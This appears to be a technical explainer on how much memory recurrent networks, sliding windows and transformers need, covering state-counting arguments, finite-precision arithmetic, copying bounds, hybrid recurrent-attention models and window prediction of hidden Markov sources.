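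Approximating to within a fixed absolute error can take even less memory. Ben Basat and colleagues describe a trader who samples the price of gold every millisecond and wants the average over the last hour (3.6 million samples) to within about 0.1 percent. Their algorithm needs about 100 bytes, while the algorithm of Datar and colleagues needs about 41 kilobytes. Storing every price in whole dollars would take about five megabytes.

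These savings disappear if inputs can cancel. Datar and colleagues prove that when inputs can be 1, 0 or −1, even estimating the sum within a constant factor needs memory proportional to the window length. They encode a string of $N/2$ bits in a window of length $N$ by writing each 1 as the pair (−1, 1) and each 0 as (1, −1), so every complete pair adds up to zero. If zeros follow, the pairs leave the window one element at a time. Whenever half a pair remains, the sum is 1 if the encoded bit is 1 and −1 if it is 0. Any estimate within a constant factor has the right sign, so the memory determines all $N/2$ bits.

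### Counting the states a function needs

The argument about 1100 and 0110 uses a general method that John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out in the 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation, including the empty one, gives the same outputs after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the number of equivalence classes of histories is the smallest number of states a machine needs to compute the function.

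Moore's lecture notes *Automata, languages, and grammars* (2019) prove the theorem for yes/no questions in two steps. First, if a machine is in the same state after two histories, it gives the same outputs whenever the same symbols follow both. Histories that are not equivalent therefore need different states, so a machine needs at least one state per class. Second, one state per class is enough, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both. This means the old class and the new symbol determine the new class, which gives the update.

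Moore's running example is the set of strings over a and b that never contain bb. It has three classes:

- bb has not occurred, and the last symbol was not b, so either symbol can safely follow.
- bb has not occurred, and the last symbol was b, so another b would break the rule.
- bb has occurred, and no continuation can repair the string.

The argument also applies to functions with more than two possible outputs, which can be computed by Moore machines, automata with an output attached to each state. *Moore Machines Duality* (Peyrière, 2021) gives a simple algorithm that turns any such machine into the smallest equivalent one. The lower bound also applies to recurrent networks, which *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) likens to Moore machines. A network that computes a function exactly must reach at least as many different hidden vectors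 as the function has classes.

Whether the 20th most recent symbol of a binary input was a 1 is a fixed-window function of order 20. Any two different windows of 20 symbols differ at some position, and appending the same symbols to both can move that position to 20th from the end, where the function's values differ. No two windows are therefore equivalent, so the function needs $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, states. If the window is initially padded with 0s, shorter histories add no further classes. Moore's notes give the same example with the third-to-last symbol, which needs eight states.

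An automaton with a million states is large because it needs a transition out of every state for each symbol. A memory made of bits can store the same state in 20 bits, one for each symbol in the window. Parity over a history of any length needs one bit because it has only two classes, even and odd. Parity over only the last 20 symbols needs 20 bits, by the same argument as for the sliding sum.

Other functions of order 20 need much less memory. To determine whether the last 20 symbols were all 1s, a machine only has to count the current run of 1s and stop counting at 20. That takes 21 states, which fit in five bits. The order alone therefore does not determine how much memory a function needs, but a function of order 20 on binary input never needs more than the full 20-bit buffer.

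The number of states needed depends on what the readout can use. In the definition above, it uses only the state. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) also lets it use the current input, because in many deep recurrent networks a residual connection carries each layer's input past the layer. For a window of 20, the state then has to cover only the 19 earlier symbols, which halves the number of states to 524,288, but parity still needs one bit.

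A machine can also have more states than the function has classes. A network could compute parity correctly by counting all the 1s and using a readout that checks whether the count is odd. Histories with two 1s and histories with four would then lead to different states, even though they have the same parity after any continuation. Moore explains that each state of a correct automaton contains histories from only one class, though several states may share a class, and that merging equivalent states gives the smallest automaton.

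Some functions have infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can compute them. The running sum of a binary stream is one example, because histories with different totals require different outputs. Moore gives a yes/no version, the set of strings with equally many a's and b's. A history of $i$ a's and a history of $j$ a's are not equivalent when $i \neq j$, because appending $i$ b's balances only the first. An automaton with $n$ states can only count up to about $n$.

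The running sum still belongs to Tang and Glass's recursive class because a state of one number counts as constant-size however many digits the number has, so the state can take infinitely many values. A computer that stores each number in a fixed number of bits has only finitely many states, so the total eventually becomes incorrect. Nowak and colleagues therefore treat the arithmetic as part of the model.

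## How much a constant-size state can hold

A state of one number can store an entire binary sequence, because there is no limit on how many digits the number may have, so the recursive class is far larger than it looks.

### A whole history in one number

Start with $m_0 = 0$ and apply the update

$$m_t = \frac{m_{t-1} + 2x_t + 1}{4}, \qquad x_t \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Dividing by 4 moves every base-4 digit of the old number one place to the right. The new input then fills the first place after the point, with a 1 if $x_t = 0$ and a 3 if $x_t = 1$. The inputs 1, 0, 1 give:

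| Step | Input | $m_t$ | $m_t$ in base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0 + 3)/4 = 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 | (0.75 + 1)/4 = 0.4375 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 1 | (0.4375 + 3)/4 = 0.859375 | 0.313 |

The digits record the inputs from newest to oldest, and comparing the number with 1/2 recovers the newest input. A number that starts with the digit 3 is at least 3/4, and a number that starts with the digit 1 is below 1/2. Since 0.859375 is above 1/2, the last input was a 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 gives 0.4375, the state one step earlier. That is below 1/2, so the previous input was a 0, and multiplying by 4 and subtracting 1 gives 0.75. That is above 1/2, so the input before that was a 1, and multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 leaves 0, which marks the start of the sequence.

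Each history produces a different number, so with exact arithmetic the recursive functions with constant-size memory include every function of a binary history. The same encoding works for larger alphabets if the base is larger.

### Turing machines with exact arithmetic

In this example the update is simple and the readout does all the decoding. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network can also do the decoding, and can then compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite control unit and an unlimited tape, which it reads and writes one cell at a time. It is the standard model of what an algorithm can compute.

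The proof treats the tape as two stacks, lists that give access only to the top item. One stack holds the tape to the left of the current cell and the other holds the tape to the right, so the machine moves along the tape by taking a symbol off one stack and putting one on the other. The network stores each stack as a number $q$ in the base-4 code above. Adding a symbol $I$ uses the same update as before, replacing $q$ with $q/4 + I/2 + 1/4$, and removing it replaces $q$ with $4q - 2I - 1$.

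Each unit of the network computes a weighted sum of the other units plus a constant, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping $4q - 2$ gives exactly 1 if the top symbol is a 1 and exactly 0 if it is a 0, because no valid code falls between 1/2 and 3/4. Base 2 would leave no such gap. Codes such as 0.0111… and 0.1000… can be arbitrarily close even though their first digits differ, so no weighted sum with fixed weights could separate all such pairs.

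Siegelmann and Sontag show that for every Turing machine, there is a finite network with rational weights that computes the same function. The network takes about four steps for each step of the machine, plus a number of steps proportional to the input length. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

The theorem relies on two assumptions. Each state must be stored as an exact fraction, which needs more digits as the tape fills up. The network must also be free to keep running after the input ends, until it signals on a separate output that the answer is ready. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, object that networks for language processing meet neither condition, since they run on 32-bit numbers and take one step per input. A 32-bit floating-point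 number has 24 significant binary digits and the encoding uses two per symbol, so it can store only twelve symbols exactly, though Weiss and colleagues put the limit at roughly 15. They also think training is unlikely to find such a delicate construction.

The clipping function also matters. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that a network can simulate only finite automata if each unit outputs just 0 or 1, depending on whether its sum passes a threshold.

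### Counting the states of a real network

If a computer stores each number in $k$ bits, a state of $D$ numbers occupies $kD$ bits and can take at most $2^{kD}$ values. A recurrent network with $D$ units and $k$ bits per unit is therefore a finite automaton with $2^{kD}$ states, which Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) state as a proposition in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*.

The three-layer LSTM that Tang and Glass trained has a state of 3,072 numbers. At 32 bits each, that is 98,304 bits, which allows up to $2^{98{,}304}$ states, a number with 29,593 digits. Nobody could write out an automaton with that many states as a table. Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, describe recurrent networks as compact representations of very large automata, with an update function in place of the table.

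Conversely, a plain recurrent network can simulate any finite automaton. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that plain recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages. Their construction uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The network has one unit for each pair of an automaton state and an input symbol, an idea that goes back to Marvin Minsky in 1954.

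The push-button light has two states and two symbols, so it needs four units. The unit (OFF, 1) is 1 if the light has just gone OFF on reading a 1, and the other units work the same way. Suppose the light is ON and someone presses the button:

- The matrix for the old state adds 1 to the two units that can follow ON, which are (OFF, 1) and (ON, 0).
- The matrix for the input adds 1 to the two units whose symbol is 1, which are (OFF, 1) and (ON, 1).
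- A constant subtracts 1 from every unit.

This leaves 1 in (OFF, 1), 0 in (ON, 0) and (ON, 1), and −1 in (OFF, 0), which the ReLU turns into 0. The light is now OFF. The network computes parity on inputs of any length. Rounding never affects the result because the only values that occur are −1, 0, 1 and 2.

### Totals that outgrow their format

The running sum of $t$ inputs, each 0 or 1, has $t + 1$ possible values, so the state needs about $\log_2 t$ bits to store it. This number grows slowly but has no upper limit.

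A floating-point counter fails by getting stuck. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but it skips from there to 2,050. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives a result halfway between the two, which the standard rule rounds back to 2,048. Nowak and colleagues call this loss of a small number in addition "absorption". A counter that adds 1 at every step therefore stays at 2,048. In 32-bit floating point, it gets stuck at $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. At 100 speech frames per second, a 16-bit counter works for about 20 seconds and a 32-bit counter for nearly 47 hours.

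Unsigned integers usually wrap around instead, so an 8-bit counter goes from 255 back to 0. The total is then wrong, but its parity is still correct because 256 is even. A stuck floating-point total is even whatever the true count, so a network that computes parity by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd will fail in 16-bit floating point soon after 2,048 ones. The one-bit update for parity always works in both formats.

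### Which networks can count

The size of the state isn't the only limit on counting, because the update also has to be able to add. Weiss and colleagues compared the LSTM with the plain Elman network and with the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler gated network from 2014. An LSTM counts easily. With both gates at 1 and candidate content of 1 or −1, its cell goes up or down by one. The GRU computes each entry of its new state as a weighted average,

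$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t,$$

where the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. An average of numbers in that range stays in the range, so a GRU can't keep adding 1. It can only count by moving in small steps that must stay precise. The Elman network with a squashing function has the same problem. With ReLU it can count, using one unit for increases and another for decreases.

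To see what networks learn in practice, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM remained accurate up to $n = 256$, and one of its cell entries rose on a's and fell on b's. The GRU made mistakes even within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once $n$ exceeded 38. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100 percent and the GRU 87 percent. When the strings had a third block of $n$ c's and training went up to $n = 50$, the LSTM scored 98.6 percent and the GRU 86.9 percent.

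The LSTM's count was slightly inaccurate because its gates never opened or closed completely. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, if a cell goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b, the errors accumulate and the network eventually accepts the wrong strings. The LSTM failed this way at a few hundred symbols, far below the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

Weiss and colleagues describe the LSTM's counting as unbounded, which is true only if the cell can hold arbitrarily large whole numbers. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the LSTM is still a finite automaton. Its advantage is that a single cell entry can count to about 16 million in steps of one, which the LSTM can easily produce by keeping its gates open.

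An Elman network might try to store the count in binary instead, spread over several units, with a positive value standing for 1 and a negative value for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that this is impossible for a counter of three or more bits that goes up on one symbol and down on another. Before squashing, the new state is $V h$ plus a vector that depends only on the symbol, and squashing with tanh keeps the sign. Consider the middle bit of a three-bit counter:

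- From 1 (001), going up gives 010 and going down gives 000. The middle unit must be positive after the "up" symbol and negative after the "down" symbol, so "up" must add more to it than "down" does.
- From 3 (011), going up gives 100 and going down gives 010. Now "down" must add more than "up".

The two requirements contradict each other. Adding units doesn't help, because $V h$ is the same for both symbols and cancels out. The network can still count up and down between 0 and 7 with Minsky's construction, but that takes 16 units for a state that fits in three bits.

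### Automata that assign probabilities

A language model has to output probabilities as well as keep track of a state, and this can require even more units. Svete and Cotterell prove that language models built on Elman networks with units that output only 0 or 1 are equivalent to deterministic probabilistic finite automata. Each state of such an automaton assigns a probability to every next symbol and to the end of the string, and the current state and the symbol that occurs together determine the next state. An n-gram table is one example, with one state per context.

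A network with $D$ units has $2^D$ possible hidden vectors, so 20 units have about a million, but they cannot in general represent an automaton with a million states. Svete and Cotterell prove that for some automata with $N$ states over an alphabet of size $A$, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to $NA$, the same rate as in Minsky's construction. A 1995 result of Piotr Indyk shows that a number proportional to $A\sqrt{N}$ would be enough if the network only had to follow the transitions.

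The network needs the extra units because of the readout. An automaton's states can have unrelated probabilities, while the network computes all its scores by multiplying the hidden vector by one shared matrix. With $D$ units, those scores can vary in at most $D$ independent directions. Automata whose states share patterns in their probabilities can need far fewer units. Svete and Cotterell doubt that trained networks use a construction like Minsky's, since trained networks tend to spread information over many units.

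Some simple sources of text cannot be represented by any deterministic finite automaton. In Svete and Cotterell's example, a string starts with a, and the source then picks one of two hidden modes with equal probability. In one mode, each next symbol is b with probability 0.9 and c, which ends the string, with probability 0.1. In the other mode, the two probabilities are swapped. The probability that c comes next is 0.5 after a, 0.18 after ab and about 0.11 after abb. It keeps falling towards 0.1 without reaching it, so there are infinitely many different predictions, and making them all exactly would take infinitely many states. A finite network can still come very close, because after a few b's the remaining differences are tiny.

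### Why the theorems disagree

Taken together, these theorems look contradictory. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. Weiss and colleagues concluded that a finite-precision ReLU network is more powerful than any finite automaton, while Korsky and Berwick proved that it is exactly as powerful. Nowak and colleagues explain the conflict by the arithmetic each result assumes. They define an arithmetic model as a set of allowed numbers, a set of operations, and a rule that maps each result back to an allowed number. The main models behave as follows:

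| Arithmetic | When a result is too large | Memory per number after $t$ steps | Does the order of additions matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | never happens | up to proportional to $t$ | no |
| Exact integers | never happens | up to proportional to $t$ | no |
| Floating point | becomes infinite | fixed | yes |
| Signed integers with clamping | stays at the limit | fixed | yes |
| Unsigned integers with wraparound | starts again from 0 | fixed | no |

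Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem holds for exact fractions, and the unbounded counters of Weiss and colleagues need exact integers. Korsky and Berwick's theorem holds when memory is fixed, which makes every network a finite automaton.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't carry over to a real computer just by allowing for a small error, because small errors can add up without limit on arbitrarily long inputs. Rounding also breaks basic rules of algebra, such as associativity. In 32-bit floating point, $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ is 0, while $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ is 1. According to Nowak and colleagues, Siegelmann and Sontag's construction, run in floating point with a fixed order of operations, can't even recognise all the regular languages.

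Finite arithmetic can also make a network more powerful than its formula suggests. Suppose a computer clamps every result to the range from −7 to 7. Subtracting 7 from −3 gives −10, which is clamped to −7, and adding 7 then gives 0. Starting from 3, the same steps give −4 and then 3. Subtracting 7 and then adding it back therefore turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, as the ReLU does. Nowak and colleagues use this to show that an update written without a nonlinear function can simulate every finite automaton, provided that the result is clamped after each addition. The arithmetic therefore also affects which regular languages each linear recurrent architecture can recognise.

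### Copying needs a state that grows

No finite arithmetic, however, lets a fixed-size state copy arbitrarily long strings. Suppose a network reads a string of $n$ symbols and then has to reproduce it. Once the string has ended, the outputs depend only on the state, so by the Myhill–Nerode argument every string needs a state of its own. Copying every string of length $n$ over an alphabet of $A$ symbols therefore takes at least $A^n$ different states. A state of $B$ bits has at most $2^B$, so

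$$n \le \frac{B}{\log_2 A}.$$

Tang and Glass's LSTM has a state of 98,304 bits, so it can copy at most 98,304 arbitrary binary symbols without error. If the symbols are tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, each takes 16.6 bits and the limit is about 5,900 tokens. Beyond the limit, the highest possible accuracy on random strings falls quickly. A network with $B$ bits of state can produce at most $2^B$ different copies, so it can correctly copy at most half of the binary strings that are one symbol over the limit, and fewer than one in a thousand of those that are ten symbols over.

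Counters don't remove the limit, even if they can grow without bound. Weiss and colleagues show this for palindromes made of a string, a middle marker and the same string reversed. A network must remember the first half to recognize them. A machine with $Q$ control states and $c$ counters that change by at most 1 per step, or reset to 0, can be in at most $Q(2n+1)^c$ different configurations after $n$ symbols. With four control states and two counters, it has at most 2,500 possible configurations after 12 symbols, fewer than the 4,096 binary strings of that length.

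A transformer avoids the bound because its memory grows with the text. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its width, and that models with a fixed-size state cannot. In their experiments, transformers did better than fixed-state models on synthetic copying tasks, and pretrained transformers were far better at copying and retrieving information from a text. Whether the bound explains the fixed-state models' weaker results depends on how close those models came to it.

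### A window and a state in the same model

A recent model lets researchers compare the two kinds of memory at realistic sizes. Olmo 3 7B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses sliding-window attention over 4,096 tokens in three out of four layers and full attention in the rest. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and trained the resulting model, Olmo Hybrid 7B, in much the same way.

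A sliding-window layer with 8 heads and a window of 4,096 tokens stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, per head and per token. That is 8.4 million numbers, or 16 MiB at 16 bits each. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores one 192 by 96 matrix for each of its 30 heads, which is 552,960 numbers, or 1.05 MiB. The recurrent state is about 15 times smaller, and the same memory would hold an attention window of 270 tokens.

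The recurrent state has 8.8 million bits. At 16.6 bits per token, it could in principle store about 530,000 tokens, 130 times as many as the window covers. The window needs so much memory because it uses 32,768 bits for each token, nearly 2,000 times as many as are needed to identify it.

A Gated DeltaNet layer can't use its bits that efficiently either, because of how it reads and writes. Each head updates its matrix $S$ and computes its output $y$ by

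$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

The key $k_t$ is a vector of length 1, $v_t$ is the value to store, and $q_t$ is the query. With $\alpha_t = 1$ and $\beta_t = 1/2$, the update erases the value stored under $k_t$ and writes $v_t$ there, so a later query equal to $k_t$ returns exactly $v_t$. Values stored under keys at right angles to $k_t$ stay the same. But in 96 dimensions, at most 96 keys can be at right angles to each other. Any further key is a combination of these, so writing to it disturbs the older values. A head can therefore recall at most 96 arbitrary values exactly, and the whole layer at most 2,880.

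A layer may recall more than 2,880 tokens in practice, because recall only has to be accurate enough to pick the right token, and many more keys can be nearly at right angles than exactly at right angles. Each value still takes up 192 numbers, or 3,072 bits, to identify a token that needs 17 bits. A decay factor $\alpha_t$ below 1 also makes older values fade. At 0.99 per step, less than one percent of a stored value would remain after 500 steps.

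Despite its smaller memory, Olmo Hybrid trained more efficiently than Olmo 3. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and the same prediction error on web text with 35 percent fewer. By the end of the main training run, on up to 6 trillion tokens, it scored higher in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6). After a further stage of training, it led in all five main test areas, although its lead in code was under one point.

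On RULER, a benchmark that includes finding information in long texts, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method for extending the context. Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 with another method, which drops the usual position encodings. At 4,000 tokens, where every layer of Olmo 3 could see almost the whole text, Olmo 3 led by about three points.

A quarter of the layers in both models keep full attention and can look up any earlier token, so Olmo Hybrid doesn't have to store the text in its recurrent states. Its scores show that replacing windows with states can help when some layers keep full attention, but they don't measure how much a fixed-size state can recall alone. The two models' later training stages also differed somewhat in data and batch size, so the savings in the main training run are the cleaner comparison.

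### Recall fails long before the state is full

In experiments, models with only recurrent layers have failed at loads far below any limit set by the number of bits in their state. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, gave small recurrent models key-value pairs and later asked for the value of a given key. Models that could recall 32 pairs fell to chance when they had to retrieve 4 pairs hidden among distractors. With the same architecture and state size, accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000 when training began with short distances between a pair and its question and gradually lengthened them. Boesch and Wee conclude that the models failed because of interference when training gave few signals about what to store, not because of limited capacity.

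They also found that part of the reported gap between architectures came from a short convolution, a separate component that mixes each token with a few tokens just before it. Adding one raised recall accuracy by about 0.5. Mamba, a widely used recurrent architecture, includes a short convolution, so comparisons between Mamba and recurrent layers without one had partly measured the effect of the convolution.

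A test with a larger memory gives a similar result. Larson (2026), in *Constant-Memory Recall*, trained a small DeltaNet model with 32 KiB of state to remember 32 new key-value pairs per sequence, and it chose the right value 99.95 percent of the time. Adding filler text to stretch the sequence to 1,798 tokens barely affected accuracy. With 48 pairs, accuracy stayed near chance, but Larson gave that model only a quarter of the training and doesn't treat the result as a capacity limit. Even at 17 bits for each key and each value, 48 pairs take about 1,600 bits, less than one percent of the 262,144 bits in the state.

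*On Memory* (2025) found that a larger recurrent state did not consistently improve models that predict future video frames, which suggests that capacity was not the main problem. Quadrupling the state from 512 to 2,048 made predicted frames slightly more similar to the real ones at 20 steps but less similar at 10 and 50 steps. An LSTM variant with a matrix as its state outperformed both versions.

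Tests with ordinary text need an additional control, since a model can guess many words of a passage without remembering it. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) compares DeltaNet with full attention on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, before and after training on copying. It scores each model with and without a first reading of the passage. During the test, the model receives the correct preceding words of the copy, so its score without a first reading measures how well it guesses. Only the difference between the two scores is evidence of memory.

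What a state must hold also depends on when the question arrives. A model that reads a thousand names and phone numbers before the question has to store all of them, but a model that reads the question first only has to store one number. In an experiment described in *When Less Memory Helps* (2026), Arora and colleagues repeated the prompt so that a recurrent language model read the text a second time with the question already in its state. Recall improved with no change to the size of the state.

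## How well a window can predict a source that has a state

A window that cannot compute a function exactly may still predict almost as well as a model that can, because prediction scores are averages over many symbols and the window's predictions may be wrong on only a few of them. The usual score is the loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next symbol. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. The entropy rate of a source is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach, even one that uses the whole past. The excess loss of a window is the average loss of the best predictor that uses only the window, minus the entropy rate.

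### The even process

This gap can be calculated exactly for the even process, a source with two states, A and B, that writes 0s and 1s. In A it either writes a 0 and stays in A or writes a 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. In B it always writes a 1 and returns to A. Every run of 1s between two 0s therefore has even length.

One bit of state is enough to predict this source from the first 0 onwards. A 0 sets the bit to A, and each 1 swaps A and B. Since the machine enters B after half of its coin flips, it spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. The next symbol has one bit of entropy in A and none in B, so the entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol.

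No window of fixed length predicts this source exactly. For any window length $\kappa$, a 0 followed by $\kappa$ 1s and a 0 followed by $\kappa + 1$ 1s have the same last $\kappa$ symbols. But one history leaves the source in state A, where a 0 comes next half the time, and the other leaves it in state B, where a 0 is impossible.

How much this failure hurts prediction depends on how often it happens. If the window contains a 0, counting the 1s after it gives the state, and the window predicts as well as the one-bit machine. The state is ambiguous only when the window is all 1s. With $\kappa = 10$, a machine that starts in A writes ten 1s if five coin flips all come up 1, which has probability 1/32. A machine that starts in B always writes a 1 first and then also needs five flips, so its probability is 1/32 too. One window in 32 is therefore all 1s.

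Because the two starting points are equally likely to produce ten 1s, such a window is no evidence about the state, and the odds stay at two to one in favour of A. The best prediction gives the next 1 a probability of $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$, and its average loss is 0.918 bits. With the state known, the average would be 0.667. The difference is 0.252 bits, and spread over all windows it comes to

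$$\frac{0.252}{32} \approx 0.008 \text{ bits per symbol}.$$

The same calculation works for every even $\kappa$:

| Window $\kappa$ | Windows that are all 1s | Excess loss (bits per symbol) | Different windows that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.126 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.008 | 232 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00025 | 28,656 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0000002 | 433,494,436 |

The excess loss halves with every two symbols added to the window. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2003) found the same rate by fitting a curve to numerical estimates. But the loss on an all-1s window stays 0.252 bits too high at every length, so longer windows help only by making such cases rarer.

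The error is easier to see if the window model writes sequences itself. With $\kappa = 10$ it makes no mistakes until it has written ten 1s in a row, which happens after one 0 in 32. From then on it stops the run with probability 1/3 at every step, whether the length is even or odd. Two fifths of these long runs end at an odd length, so about one run in 80 breaks the only rule the source has. (This counts the empty runs between neighbouring 0s.)

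### The Markov order of a source

The even process is a hidden Markov source: its states form a Markov chain, but an observer sees only the symbols. *The Many Roads to Synchrony* (James, Mahoney and colleagues, 2010) defines the Markov order of a source as the smallest number of past symbols that predicts the next one as well as the whole past does. A hidden Markov source can have any order from zero to infinity, and the even process has infinite order.

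Neither the entropy rate nor the number of states determines a process's Markov order. The golden mean process emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, except that after a 0 it always emits a 1. Like the even process, it has two states, occupied two thirds and one third of the time, and an entropy rate of 2/3 bit per symbol. But the even process has infinite order, while the golden mean process has order one because its last symbol determines its state.

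To find the order, James and colleagues start with the set of all states the machine could be in and follow how each symbol changes that set. The order is infinite if an observer can read forever without the set shrinking to a single state. In the even process, reading a 1 leaves the set {A, B} unchanged, so the order is infinite. The same permutation of states kept languages from being definite.

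The test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. If the coin in the even process is loaded to come up 1 nine times out of ten, the order is still infinite, but the excess loss falls much more slowly as the window grows. A window of ten then has an excess loss of 0.030 bits, 12 percent of the new entropy rate, and it takes a window of about 100 to match the excess loss of a window of 20 with a fair coin.

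James and colleagues examined 1,132,613 binary machines with six states, each with equally likely transitions, and found that 98 percent had infinite order. An observer's uncertainty about the state still falls exponentially fast in such machines. James and colleagues conjecture that the share of sequences that keep the state hidden goes to zero as length grows, as it does for the runs of 1s in the even process.

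### A bound for every source

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a much more general result. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the past and the future of a source, meaning the number of bits by which knowledge of everything so far reduces the uncertainty about everything to come. Then the best predictor with a window of $\kappa$ symbols satisfies

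$$\text{average excess loss} \le \frac{I}{\kappa}.$$

A window of $I/\varepsilon$ symbols is therefore enough for an average error of $\varepsilon$.

The proof bounds the excess loss of an observer who forgets everything, then reads and remembers $\kappa$ new symbols. At each step, the excess loss equals the information that the new symbol carries about the forgotten past, beyond what the symbols since then have already supplied. This is because a symbol that the past would have helped to predict also gives information about that past. By the chain rule for information, these amounts add up to at most $I$ over the block, because the block is part of the future. The average excess loss over the $\kappa$ steps is therefore at most $I/\kappa$. A window of $\kappa$ symbols always contains at least what this observer remembers, so it does at least as well.

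For the even process, the excess losses of windows of length 0 to 4 are 0.252, 0.208, 0.126, 0.104 and 0.063. Over all window lengths they add up to 0.918 bits, the value of $I$ that Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) give for this source in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. Crutchfield and Feldman prove that this sum equals $I$ for any source whose statistics do not change over time. At $\kappa = 10$ the theorem allows an excess loss of 0.092, more than ten times the true figure.

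The theorem is useful for hidden Markov sources because the past can affect the future only through the current state, so $I$ is at most $\log_2 n$ for a source with $n$ states. With 1,024 states, the past and future share at most ten bits, so a window of 100 symbols predicts the source to within 0.1 bits on average.

It does not matter how long the source takes to forget its starting point, or whether it ever does. Sharan and colleagues give the example of a machine that repeats a fixed binary string forever. Its position in the string always depends on where it started, however long ago that was. But in a random string of 1,000 symbols, nearly every stretch of 20 occurs only once, so the last 20 symbols almost always reveal the position.

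For some sources, the window has to be as long as the theorem allows. Suppose a source writes 990 random bits, repeats the first ten of them, and starts again. Even when given its position in the cycle, a predictor with a window of 980 symbols has to guess all ten repeated bits. Its average loss is 0.01 bits per symbol, almost exactly the theorem's bound.

### Contexts to learn

The theorem is about the best window predictor, which has the true probabilities for every context. An n-gram model has to estimate those probabilities from data and store them in a table. In the example with 1,024 states, if the symbols are 26 letters and a space, a window of 100 has about $10^{143}$ possible contexts, while the hidden Markov model has only about 1.1 million probabilities. Even for the even process, a window of 20 needs a table of 28,656 contexts to predict nearly as well as a machine with two states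 and one coin.

Sharan and colleagues show that the difficulty is partly computational. With unlimited computing time, the data needed to learn a hidden Markov model grows only with its number of parameters. But if a conjecture about the hardness of certain constraint problems holds, no efficient algorithm can predict every such source with a large alphabet well from much less data than the window table needs. The difficulty therefore also affects recurrent networks, since training has to find the right state update.

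An exact predictor can need more than $I$ bits of memory. For the golden mean process, $I \approx 0.25$ bits, but the state that any optimal predictor must track has an entropy of 0.918 bits. Sharan and colleagues cite a result that the gap between $I$ and the memory needed is exponential for some pairs of past and future.

### Sources on which windows fail

A window can fail to predict a fully determined symbol and still have a low average loss. Suppose a source emits 1,000 random bits, then one bit that gives their parity, and starts again. A model with a state can predict the parity by storing one bit for the running parity and a counter for the position. A window of 999 symbols is missing one of the random bits, so it can only guess the parity. Its excess loss is only 0.001 bits per symbol, because the 1,000 random bits are equally unpredictable for every model. Sharan and colleagues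 note that random guessing at every step is nearly optimal here.

Adding more parity bits to the source increases the window's loss. Suppose the source writes 1,000 random bits and then 500 parities, each over its own random selection of those bits. A predictor that keeps 500 running parities in its state predicts every parity correctly, and its average loss is 2/3 bit per symbol. A window of up to 500 symbols always misses at least half of the random bits, so each parity looks like a fresh coin flip. Its average loss is about one bit per symbol, 50% above the optimum. This does not contradict the theorem, because past and future can share 500 bits, which makes the bound at $\kappa = 500$ close to one bit.

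Crutchfield and Feldman study the smallest source of this type, which repeatedly writes two random bits and then their parity. This source also has infinite order, because a long run of 0s could start at any position in the cycle. According to their fitted curve, a window of ten still has an excess loss of about 0.06 bits, compared with 0.008 for the even process.

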